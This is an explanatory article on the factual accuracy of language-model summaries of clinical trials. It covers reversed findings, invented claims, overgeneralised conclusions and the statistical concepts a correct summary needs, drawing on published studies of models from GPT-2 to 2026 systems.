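# Factual correctness of machine-generated clinical trial summaries, and why ROUGE scores miss the errors

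## What a correct summary of a trial has to say

A randomised controlled trial, or trial for short, assigns patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and then compares the two groups' outcomes. Because chance decides who gets which, a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment rather than to differences between the patients in each group. This makes well-run trials the most reliable evidence on whether a treatment helps.

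Many people read only the abstract of a trial, and often only its last lines, where the researchers give their conclusion. Language models can now write a conclusion from the rest of the abstract, or from several abstracts on the same question, as a sentence or short paragraph in the style of a medical journal. The text usually reads well, but it sometimes misstates what the trial found. Such mistakes barely affect the usual automatic score, ROUGE, which counts the words the text shares with a conclusion written by a person.

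### An invented trial

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people aged 65 or over who have just left hospital after treatment for heart failure. A computer randomly assigns 500 of them to a new tablet, drug A, and 500 to a placebo that looks the same. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose readmission to hospital within six months as the primary outcome, the one result on which they will judge the drug. Within that time, 100 patients on drug A (20%) and 125 on placebo (25%) are readmitted.

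The risk is 20% with the drug and 25% in the comparison group. That is an absolute difference of 5 percentage points and a relative reduction of one-fifth (a risk ratio of 0.80). The same relative reduction would lower a risk of 2.5% only to 2%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which explains the reporting standard for trials, says that both absolute and relative effects are required, because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure.

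Two groups of 500 patients would differ a little by chance even if drug A had no effect. The 95% confidence interval allows for this by giving a range of values for the true difference, calculated by a method that would capture the truth in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. Here it runs from a readmission rate 10.2 percentage points lower with drug A to one 0.2 points higher. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. Here it is 0.058, slightly above the conventional cutoff of 0.05 for statistical significance. If one fewer patient on drug A had been readmitted, p would have been 0.049.

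The drug also has a cost. Dizziness troubles 60 patients on drug A (12%) and 30 on placebo (6%).

A careful one-sentence conclusion might read: "In people aged 65 or over who had recently left hospital after treatment for heart failure, drug A did not significantly reduce readmission within six months compared with placebo (20% against 25%), though the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, and dizziness was twice as common with the drug." A writer can get each of the sentence's many parts wrong separately. Medical researchers call the first four parts in the table below PICO, for population, intervention, comparison and outcome.

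| Part | In the invented trial | A way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People aged 65 or over, just out of hospital after heart failure | "In adults with heart failure..." |
| Intervention | Drug A | "Drugs of this class..." |
| Comparison | Placebo | "...compared with standard treatment" |
| Outcome | Readmission within six months | "...did not reduce deaths" |
| Direction of effect | Fewer readmissions on the drug | "Readmissions rose with drug A" |
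| Size | 25% down to 20% | "...cut readmissions by 20 points" |
| Statistical significance | p = 0.058, not significant | "...significantly reduced readmission" |
| Certainty | One trial, with an interval that just reaches no effect | "Drug A clearly works", or "clearly does not" |
| Harms | Dizziness in 12% against 6% | "...was well tolerated" |

No short conclusion can hold all nine parts with their numbers. An omission is an error only when it would lead the reader to believe something the trial does not support. Leaving the confidence interval out of "did not significantly reduce readmission" does little damage, but leaving the dizziness out of a sentence that recommends the drug is more serious. Hopewell and colleagues warn that omitting important harms from an abstract can seriously mislead readers about the balance of benefit and harm.

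### "No significant difference" and "does not work"

"Drug A did not significantly reduce readmission" reports a test result, while "Drug A does not work" is a claim about the drug that the invented trial does not support. The trial's data are about equally consistent with a drug that does nothing and one that keeps one patient in ten from being readmitted. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in favour of it. Human authors have long confused the two as well. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, lists confusing "no evidence of an effect" with "evidence of no effect" among the common errors.

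Some trials do support the stronger claim. In a hypothetical second trial of drug A, with 10,000 patients in each group, 24.9% of those on the drug and 25.0% of those on placebo return to hospital. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer to 1.1 points more. If patients and doctors agree that a difference under 2 points would not matter to them, a writer may fairly conclude that drug A makes little or no difference to readmission. Cumpston and colleagues allow such a claim only when the interval is narrow enough to exclude a meaningful difference in either direction. Halsey describes a formal version, the equivalence test, in which researchers set the smallest difference that matters and then test whether the true effect lies within that margin.

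Both trials are labelled "not significant", but only one supports the statement that the treatment "makes no real difference". A writer who sees only the label, without the confidence interval, cannot tell whether that statement is correct. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 100,000 patients in each group, a difference of half a point would easily be significant at the 5% level, but few patients would take a tablet for so small a benefit.

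### Many trials and graded certainty

One trial seldom settles a question, so researchers write systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the trials on one question, often by pooling their results into a weighted average (called meta-analysis). Cochrane's reviews are the best known. Each has an abstract that ends with a passage headed "Authors' conclusions", which researchers studying machine summaries can use as a ready-made example of a good summary of many trials. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 4,528 Cochrane reviews for this purpose in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*. The reviews covered an average of 10 trials each, and their conclusions averaged 75 words.

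Cochrane authors also grade the certainty of the evidence, outcome by outcome, by a system known as GRADE. Certainty here means how confident one can be that the estimated effect is close to the true one. As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain, there are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers usually lower it by a level for each serious problem of five kinds:

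- risk of bias, such as patients or assessors who knew which treatment was which;
- inconsistency, when trials disagree and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, when the trials studied somewhat different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question;
- imprecision, which mostly means wide confidence intervals;
- publication bias, the suspicion that trials with disappointing results never reached print.

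One example is the evidence on compression stockings for long flights. In nine studies with 2,637 travellers, stockings cut symptomless deep vein clots to about a tenth of the usual rate, with high certainty. The estimated risk of clots in superficial veins fell by roughly half, but the confidence interval extends to a small increase, and the certainty is moderate. The most striking-looking result, a 4.7-point drop in leg swelling on a ten-point scale, has low certainty because nobody had validated the scale and the people who measured the swelling knew who had worn stockings. A summary that said only "compression stockings work" would hide the differences in certainty between these findings.

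Reviewers show the grade in their wording, using "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. In another worked example, probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea in children under five who take antibiotics, and "may" decrease it in older children. *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (Cochrane Kidney and Transplant, 2017) bases the wording on both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence for it. In a Cochrane conclusion, "may" is part of the finding, so a summary that cuts it as padding makes a different claim.

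Trial summarisation can mean two tasks. In the first, the writer must restate the result of a single trial, and everything the writer needs is in the source, the text to be summarised. In the second, the writer must draw one conclusion from several trials that may disagree, and that conclusion may appear in none of them. Wallace and colleagues describe this second kind of summary as critical, because its writers weigh strong trials against weak ones and see through spin, which is wording that trial authors use to make their results look better than the data show.

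Counting the verdicts of individual trials is not a sound way to summarize them together. If five separate trials each had exactly the numbers of the invented one, none would be significant, and a writer who counted verdicts would report that all five failed to show a benefit. Pooled, they would give the same 5-point difference with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.3 points fewer readmissions, which is clear evidence that the drug helps. Cumpston and colleagues warn reviewers against accidental vote counting through phrases such as "the majority of studies found a positive effect".

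### Correct by which standard?

Studies of machine summaries use "factual" in at least two ways. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) define factual consistency as support in the source document. Wallace and colleagues define factuality as agreement with a reference summary that a human expert wrote for the same material, and they use the Cochrane authors' conclusions as the reference. A doctor who asks whether a summary is correct may instead want to know whether what it says about the treatment is true.

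If a model receives only the first of the five trials and writes "Drug A reduces readmission," the sentence is true as far as anyone can tell from all five. But the first trial doesn't support it, because that trial's result was not significant. The sentence would agree with a reference summary written by a reviewer who pooled all five trials, but conflict with one written by a careful author who had only the first.

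In real studies, too, a reference summary can contain statements that its source doesn't support. Tang and colleagues used the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, without the conclusions, as the source, and had experts check the human-written conclusions against them. The experts put the rate of "fabricated errors", statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts, at 28%. Some of these statements were probably correct. In one case, the abstract did not mention how severe the patients' narrowed brain arteries were, but the results section of the full review did. The human-written conclusions were themselves the reference summaries, so they matched the reference perfectly even where the source didn't support them. Tang and colleagues reasonably left them out of their charts comparing the models.

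Wallace and colleagues give an example from a review of inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis. The Cochrane authors concluded that treatment "probably improves lung function and reduces exacerbation rate". A model given the trial abstracts wrote that inhaled antibiotics "are effective" against the lung infection. Compared with the Cochrane conclusion, which is the reference, the model's summary drops "probably" and changes the outcome. It looks less bad compared with the abstracts, because trial authors in this field do write without hedging. In one abstract that Wallace and colleagues show as sample input, the investigators recommend an inhaled antibiotic outright.

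A reference summary can also be wrong. *Beyond Statistical Significance* (2023), a study of how Cochrane authors interpret non-significant results, found that they rarely gave nuanced interpretations. Some may make too much of non-significant differences, and others may overlook ones that matter. The conclusions of single trials are even less reliable. Hopewell and colleagues note that abstracts frequently contain spin and sometimes make claims that the full article does not support. A model trained to match such conclusions learns their faults, and a model that avoids those faults scores lower when its summaries are compared with them.

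Support in the source is the fairest of these standards for a summary, and it is the ordinary meaning of factual correctness. A summary meets it when its conclusion reports the trial's findings as the trial supports them. Truth about the treatment is too strict a standard, since a faithful summary of a misleading trial would fail it. Agreement with a reference is a proxy, popular because human-written conclusions are plentiful and a computer can easily compare two texts.

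Correctness is separate from quality, which is how fluent, coherent and clear a text is. "Drug A significantly reduced readmission compared with placebo" is well-written medical prose, but it is false of the invented trial. "Drug A: readmit 20 v 25, n.s., dizziness double" is barely a sentence, but every part of it is correct. A rater can judge quality from the summary alone, but needs information about the trial to judge correctness.

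## How models get a trial's outcome wrong

Atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heartbeat, is the most common complication of heart bypass surgery (CABG). In one small trial, researchers gave 15 patients with this complication the drug theophylline and 15 others a placebo. Within 15 minutes, 8 of the 15 patients on theophylline (53%) had returned to normal rhythm, compared with none on placebo. A language model given the trial's abstract wrote that theophylline "did not improve early AF in patients post CABG", which names the right drug and patients but reverses the result.

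Shieh, Chuang and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Towards Understanding of Medical Randomized Controlled Trials by Conclusion Generation*. They took trial abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, removed the conclusions, and trained models to write them from the background, objective and results sections, which together averaged about 170 words.

### One word at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write a conclusion, a program feeds the abstract to the model, uses the probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker. Shieh and colleagues used greedy decoding with their best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which means they always picked the most probable token.

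Nothing in this loop makes the model work out whether the drug helped before it starts the sentence, so the reported result depends on a few words chosen partway through. In the theophylline case, the opening words, "Intravenous theophylline, via adenosine A1 receptor antagonism", come straight from the abstract's statement of purpose. The model then had to supply a result and wrote "did not improve". In the abstract, "no patient converted" describes the placebo group, and "a negative response" describes one patient who responded to theophylline five minutes too late to count. These phrases may have influenced the model's choice, but nobody has traced the computation.

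The last words of the input can change the outcome a model reports. The researchers ran GPT-2 with its input ending in either "In conclusion," or a hint, the first word of the human-written conclusion. With the hint "The", the model got the direction of theophylline's effect right, writing that the drug "may correct or modify early AF". In a trial of oxcarbazepine, an epilepsy drug, against agitation in 103 people with dementia, the hint made the result wrong. The trial found no statistically significant difference on any outcome, only a trend on one scale (p = 0.07). After "In conclusion," the model wrote that the drug "was not effective", which the raters accepted, although "not significantly better" would have been more careful. After the hint "This", it wrote "This study suggests that OXC is effective". The first four words of that sentence usually introduce a favourable finding, which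 may be why the model reported one.

### From copying networks to prompted models

The older of the two models that Shieh and colleagues compared is a pointer-generator network. At each step it can choose a word from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 or copy one from the source, and it assigns a weight to each option. Copying helps with drug names missing from the vocabulary, but it doesn't help the network interpret a result.

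One trial measured how varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, affected general craving and the extra craving set off by smoking cues in smokers who were about to quit. General craving fell more on varenicline than on placebo, but the drug did not significantly reduce cue-specific craving. The pointer-generator's summary mentioned cues and craving but not varenicline, and it broke off after the word "and". GPT-2 without a hint wrote a complete sentence but assigned the lack of effect to the wrong outcome, stating that varenicline "did not reduce general craving". With the hint, it correctly wrote that varenicline does not reduce cue-specific craving.

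GPT-2 had an advantage because it had already learned general English from 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 189,035 trial abstracts paired with their real conclusions. Medical students judged 54% of its conclusions correct without the hint and 64% with it, compared with 36% of the pointer-generator's.

Users of today's models do not fine-tune them. Developers train a far larger model on general text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and the user adds a request to the abstract. The model still writes one token at a time, but in preference training people judge whole answers instead of single words, which helps only if they check the facts. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out the trial's result before they write the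 sentence reporting it.

### Why "not" carries little weight in training

Word-by-word training, which GPT-2 went through both on web text and on the trial abstracts, adjusts the model to make the human-written words more probable. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is a sum with one term per word:

loss = −log P(word 1) − log P(word 2) − … − log P(word n)

Here P(word t) is the probability the model gave the t-th word of the real conclusion, given the abstract and the words before it. Every word has the same weight in the sum. *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a loss built this way does not explicitly promote factual consistency, which depends on the meaning of whole sentences.

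A model can lower its training loss as much by slightly improving its phrasing as by learning to read trial results. In a 20-word conclusion where one word decides whether the drug worked, a model that gives each correct word a probability of 0.5 has a total loss of 13.9, or 0.69 per word. If it learned to read results well enough to give the decisive word a probability of 0.95, the loss would drop by 0.64. The loss would drop by the same amount if the model only got better at medical phrasing and raised the other 19 words from 0.50 to 0.517. Training does penalize a wrong "not", and heavily when the model is confident in it (a probability of 0.01 for the right word adds 4.6 to the loss), but improving style offers many easier ways to lower the loss.

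Experiments on news summaries fit this account. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tried to make a summariser more accurate by leaving suspicious material out of the later stages of training. Accuracy improved when they dropped individual words with a high loss, but not when they dropped whole summaries with a high average loss. Their explanation is that an error occupies perhaps three or four words of a 20-word summary, so averaging the loss over all the words hides it.

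Models can also learn to make errors from human-written training summaries that contain things the source does not. King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, describe a news story about a football transfer that never mentions the player's position. Because 88% of the summaries of such stories that they sampled do mention it, a model trained on them supplied "midfielder", a common position but the wrong one. The same could easily happen with trials, although King and colleagues tested news and science descriptions, not trials. Shieh and colleagues left the methods section out of the input, so a comparison or a dose that appeared only there was missing, and they note that human authors put background knowledge and comments into their conclusions. A model trained on such pairs would learn to include these things and have to guess at them.

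Language models also struggle with negation more generally. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that GPT-3 and its contemporaries often ignored the word "not", that larger models were no better or worse, and that only training to follow instructions eased the problem. The problem persists in recent models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models made this mistake more often when they were more confident of the original answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight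 models contain parts that handle negation correctly, but that shortcuts in the last layers override them.

Current models mostly read phrases like "did not reduce readmission" correctly. Obeying a "not" in an odd question differs from carrying one over from a text, and *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) tested something much closer to the second. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to state in one word, positive or negative, whether each of 250 cancer trials from seven major journals had met its single primary outcome. Given the title and abstract, they were right 96–97% of the time. When the abstracts were edited to reverse the results, with as little else changed as possible, the models followed the altered text in 96–99% of cases, so they were reading the abstract and not just recalling a famous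 trial.

This task was easier than the one in 2019 because the abstracts still included the authors' conclusions, which the researchers had to edit in all 250 cases. The models could therefore find each trial's outcome already stated.

### Do models lean towards positive conclusions?

There is less evidence than one might expect that models' mistakes favour the treatment. Such a bias would be expected if an unsure model falls back on the most common wording and published trials more often report an effect than not.

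In the 2019 ratings, GPT-2 without the hint was wrong on 4 of the 7 trials that found no effect and 5 of the 29 that found one. With the hint, it was wrong on 5 of 11 and 3 of 29. These numbers are tiny, and the gap could come from guessing rather than a bias toward positive verdicts. Without the hint, the model declared an effect 28 times and 29 of the trials had one, so it did not give too many positive verdicts overall. A model that partly guesses, and guesses each verdict about as often as it occurs, will have a higher error rate on trials with the rarer outcome. The labels were also loose. "Positive" meant any statistically significant effect, good or bad, and it included a trial in which two heartburn drugs both relieved symptoms and neither did better than the other.

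Newer models show no such lean when they classify abstracts. In Windisch's test they correctly identified 96–97% of the positive trials and 96–98% of the negative ones. On the edited abstracts, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 99% of the results that now read as negative and 92% of those that now read as positive, a slight lean toward negative.

Publication bias in the medical literature could still have a subtler influence on models. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests comparing the share of positive results in print with the true success rate in trial registries, field by field, to see whether models make more errors where the gap is larger. No one has run this test yet. Models write broader conclusions than people do (the odds were nearly five times as high in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, from 2025), but a conclusion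 can be too broad and still get the direction of effect right. On present evidence, older models tended towards the usual wording, and it is unproven that current models favour positive results.

### Five types of error

Most mistakes in trial summaries fall into one of five types. The examples in the table come from Shieh and colleagues and from a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues.

| Type of error | In the source | In the summary |
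|---|---|---|
| Reversed finding | 8 of 15 patients recovered normal rhythm on theophylline, 0 of 15 on placebo | Theophylline "did not improve" the condition |
| Wrong PICO element | Varenicline did not reduce cue-specific craving | Varenicline "did not reduce general craving" |
| Invented claim | A review of exercise for neck pain, with nothing on satisfaction or quality of life | Exercise could improve both |
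| Distorted number | Two trials of magnetic stimulation after a stroke | Four trials |
| Omitted outcome or harm | General craving fell more on varenicline than on placebo | Only that varenicline does not reduce cue-specific craving |

These types of error overlap. The varenicline sentence in the second row names the wrong outcome, and it also reverses a finding, because general craving did fall on the drug. *FactPICO* (2024), a study of plain-language trial summaries, asks raters about the PICO elements and, separately, about each reported result, since a summary can name every element correctly and still be wrong about which treatment did better. The study also allows for additions, because a summary for patients often has to explain a term that the abstract doesn't, and such an explanation needn't be an error.

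Omissions are the hardest errors to judge. GPT-2's conclusions without the hint averaged 19 words, against 41 for the human ones, which made them too short to include many findings. But the human conclusion of the varenicline trial also leaves out the fall in general craving. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments* (2025), reviewers often complained that model-written synopses lacked safety information. One model, LLaMA, instead misreported it, writing that one drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had "similar efficacy but improved tolerability" compared with another, although the trial had shown no advantage in tolerability. The models in that study also had to choose which trials to cite, and GPT-4 cited one that had tested neither the right treatment nor the right group of patients.

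### ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 on Cochrane abstracts

Tang and colleagues gave the first detailed account of such errors in models not fine-tuned for the task. They took 53 recent Cochrane reviews in six fields, from Alzheimer's disease to heart failure, and removed the authors' conclusions from the abstracts. They prompted the models for four-sentence summaries. ChatGPT summarised the rest of each abstract in one set-up and only the objectives and main results in another, while GPT-3.5 summarised only the objectives and main results. One specialist per field then read the summaries in random order, together with the abstract, and rated them on five-point scales.

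The researchers identified three classes of error from the specialists' comments. Misinterpretation errors include changes in how certain a finding sounds and contradictions of the evidence, such as a statement that antipsychotics work against psychosis in dementia when the review found a negligible effect. The second class is fabricated errors, such as the claim about neck pain. In an attribute error, the summary adds a detail, omits one (such as the type of dementia) or gets one wrong (such as the number of trials).

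ChatGPT performed best when given only the objectives and main results. Fewer than 10% of its summaries contained a factual inconsistency, and fewer than 10% could have harmed a patient through a misunderstanding. The researchers traced potential harm to misinterpretation, fabricated claims and missing information, but not to attribute errors. The specialists did not consider a wrong number of trials dangerous. ChatGPT made no fabrication errors, so the neck-pain claim must have come from GPT-3.5 or a human author. The human-written conclusions contained fabrication errors at the 28% rate already described.

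When ChatGPT was also given the background, search methods and selection criteria from the abstract, its summaries covered the important findings less completely, made more factual errors and misled more often. The model seems to have had trouble picking out the results from the additional text. All three set-ups scored about the same on ROUGE and two other overlap metrics, although the specialists clearly preferred one. The percentages are rough because they come from 53 reviews, with a single judge in each field. Both models are also long out of date, so the types of error have held up better than the rates.

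### Summaries by newer models

Recent studies reach quite different results depending on how much they ask the model to write, and the best results come from short summaries with a fixed structure. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter for hospital doctors that uses OpenAI models to summarise new trials from their abstracts. When the prompt simply asked for a summary of the abstract, the summaries of a sample of 96 trials gave the correct sample size only 45% of the time and the correct comparison groups 76% of the time. A longer prompt that listed the elements to report, and told the model to leave out anything not in the abstract, raised these figures to 85% and 95%. Since a missing element counted as inaccurate, much of the improvement may have come from fewer omissions. Four summaries (4%) contained information that was not in the abstract.

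The team then checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025 for wrong or unsupported statements. They found two errors about the comparison, one about the sample size and one about the primary outcome, and none about the population, the intervention, the blinding or the placebo. That is good, but finding no errors of a given type in 30 summaries is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. One person did the checking and, more importantly, did not check direction of effect or harms, so a summary could have reversed the result and passed.

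Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, split summaries of prostate cancer abstracts into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. Ten models, from a very small Llama to GPT-4o, had written the summaries, and a panel of five models voted on whether the abstract supported each fact. The average support was 88.9%, and the panel rejected 9.6% of the facts. It rejected 40.6% of the facts in lay summaries written by people, but these came from a different collection and included background added for general readers, so the gap doesn't mean that people made four times as many mistakes. The panel agreed with human experts better than the experts agreed with one another, which reflects the difficulty of these judgements as much as the quality of the panel. Several of the researchers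 work for Pfizer.

The least encouraging result comes from *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), which tested longer summaries written for particular readers. It used 200 completed trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, 146 in cancer and the rest in mental health and type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial three times, for clinicians, patients and insurers, which made 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The models were instructed to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. An annotator scored some of the summaries on six criteria, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest mean score, 1.55. Factual accuracy, which meant getting the numbers right, averaged 2.29, and avoiding selective reporting averaged 2.71, so favouring good news was a much smaller problem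 than adding unsupported material.

Some of this may be due to the input. The models received a record with seven fields, including the title, a brief summary, the interventions and the results, but none specifically for side effects. A clinician's summary has to cover safety, and a model without safety data can either report that the data are missing or fill the gap from general knowledge.

The evidence is thin, however. Only 51 of the 1,800 summaries received human scores, all from a single annotator, so it's unclear how far another reader would have agreed. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. The 1.55 is good reason to suspect that unsupported additions are common in this kind of summary, but it isn't a rate and can't be compared with the percentages from the other studies.

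As a remedy, Williams also tried adding ten related PubMed abstracts to each prompt as background. An NLI model, which judges whether one text supports another, scored how well the trial record supported each sentence. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.0125 from starting values between 0.16 and 0.25. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, this small change is statistically significant, but a reader would hardly notice it. The NLI scores also had no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims, the most common fault (r = −0.06), so the gain is not evidence that the extra abstracts reduced such claims.

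## How summaries overstate what a trial found

A summary can mislead without containing any invented facts. In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took dulaglutide, a drug that lowers blood sugar, once a week. The researchers concluded that doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks, but had no effect on body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as dulaglutide being "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary got the drug, the patients and the direction of effect right, but it left out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it presented a result from one group of patients as a general property of the drug.

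Uwe Peters, a philosopher, and Benjamin Chin-Yee, a haematologist and philosopher, give this example in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They call the error overgeneralisation, meaning that the summary makes a broader claim than the source.

### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three markers of a broader claim: a generic statement, the present tense and a recommendation. The table applies each to one result of the invented trial of drug A: "Among people aged 65 or over who had just left hospital after heart failure, 12% of those who took drug A felt dizzy, against 6% on placebo."

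| Marker | The same result, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Generic statement (about a whole category, with no "some", "most" or number) | "Drug A makes older people dizzy." |
| Present tense | "Among people aged 65 or over who have just left hospital after heart failure, 12% of those who take drug A feel dizzy, against 6% on placebo." |
| Recommendation | "Doctors should avoid giving drug A to older patients." |

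The present-tense version keeps every detail, but it describes patients in general instead of the 1,000 people in the trial. The generic version also leaves out that 88% of those on the drug did not report dizziness. The recommendation overstates the result most, because it requires weighing dizziness against any benefit, and the original sentence doesn't mention benefit. Generic statements are in the present tense by definition, so the first two markers overlap.

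### What ten models did with 200 abstracts

The researchers collected the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of four general medical journals and four multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts under several prompts and settings. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote another 600 summaries, of 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two experts classed each text as broad if its statements of results contained any of the three markers. A third researcher classed 100 of the texts again without knowing where each came from, and mostly agreed with them (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was between 0.79 and 0.95).

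The models differed widely. The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts, which all ten models summarised.

| Writer | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
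| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised more often than the abstracts, by up to 73 percentage points. The Claude models had the rates closest to the abstracts', and the researchers report that Claude did not tend to overgeneralise, because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That conclusion is too strong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was double that of the abstracts (p = 0.064), because a non-significant difference does not show that there was no difference.

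Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may be responsible, since people who compare answers may favour those that sound confident and widely applicable. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than the odds ratio. If 25% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 62% of the models' summaries would have one, or two and a half times as many. The comparison included no Claude models. Among the models it did include, the odds ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, when the researchers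 used it outside the ChatGPT website, to about 29 for DeepSeek.

Telling models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" made broad conclusions more likely overall, with odds 1.90 times as high as with a simple request. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.02, where the researchers had set a stricter cutoff of 0.025 to allow for multiple analyses), and the effect varied by model. DeepSeek's rate almost doubled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. The researchers suggest that the instruction may backfire, just as people who try not to think of something can end up thinking of it more, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this in models. A general request for accuracy also gives a model little to act on, whereas the *Trial Files* prompt listed the elements to report.

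Temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable next token, had a larger effect. At temperature 0, a model almost always picks the most probable token. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower in the 400 summaries that models wrote at 0 than in those written at 0.7. Most people use models through chat websites, where they can't change the temperature.

### Is a broader sentence always an error?

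Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generic and present-tense statements are a normal part of science when the evidence supports them, and they did not judge whether it did. They compared each summary with its source, reasoning that someone who asks only for a summary should get claims no broader than the original. That is a fair rule, but for the four older models, at least, the headline figure is in effect a count of changes in tense. In every row of the detailed results for these models, the number of summaries that went from restricted to broad claims equals the number that went from past to present tense (23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41 for GPT-4 Turbo).

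The leading medical journals prefer the past tense, and only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from the multidisciplinary journals. A model that writes about a drug trial in the style of *Nature* will therefore score badly even if it interprets the trial correctly.

The researchers' examples each count as one overgeneralisation, but some are more serious than others. In one trial, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had significantly more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. It left out the osteoarthritis and the 90 days, but few surgeons would be misled. Another study concluded that a procedure to restore blood flow in threatened limbs was safe and that surgeons could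 perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", but surgeons' ability to complete an operation doesn't show that it works better than the alternatives.

Grawitch makes a broader version of this objection in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious and that scientists routinely go further in their discussion sections, so the study measures departures from the abstract's wording and cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. He is right about the rates, but this doesn't excuse cases like the limb procedure. The title of Utrecht University's news article about the research, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, goes beyond what the researchers measured.

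Wording affects how widely readers think a finding applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions in generic, past-tense or hedged form ("might", "the study suggests"). On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones, and hedged versions 0.30 lower. These differences are modest, and the past tense may do little to prevent overgeneralization, because people without postgraduate degrees still read past-tense claims as applying widely, while psychologists and biomedical researchers read them more narrowly.

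The same study is the best evidence so far on newer models. The researchers ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through the same questions 50 times each, and both interpreted the generic claims more broadly than laypeople did. The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 26 of 50 runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2, compared with 6% of the people who picked a wording. These are preferences about wording, and a model may write differently when summarising a real abstract.

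No one seems to have repeated the full summarising test on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the original study's three prompts on one paper, with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the effect. He notes that this is only an anecdote. The rates in the table are best read as describing models up to early 2025.

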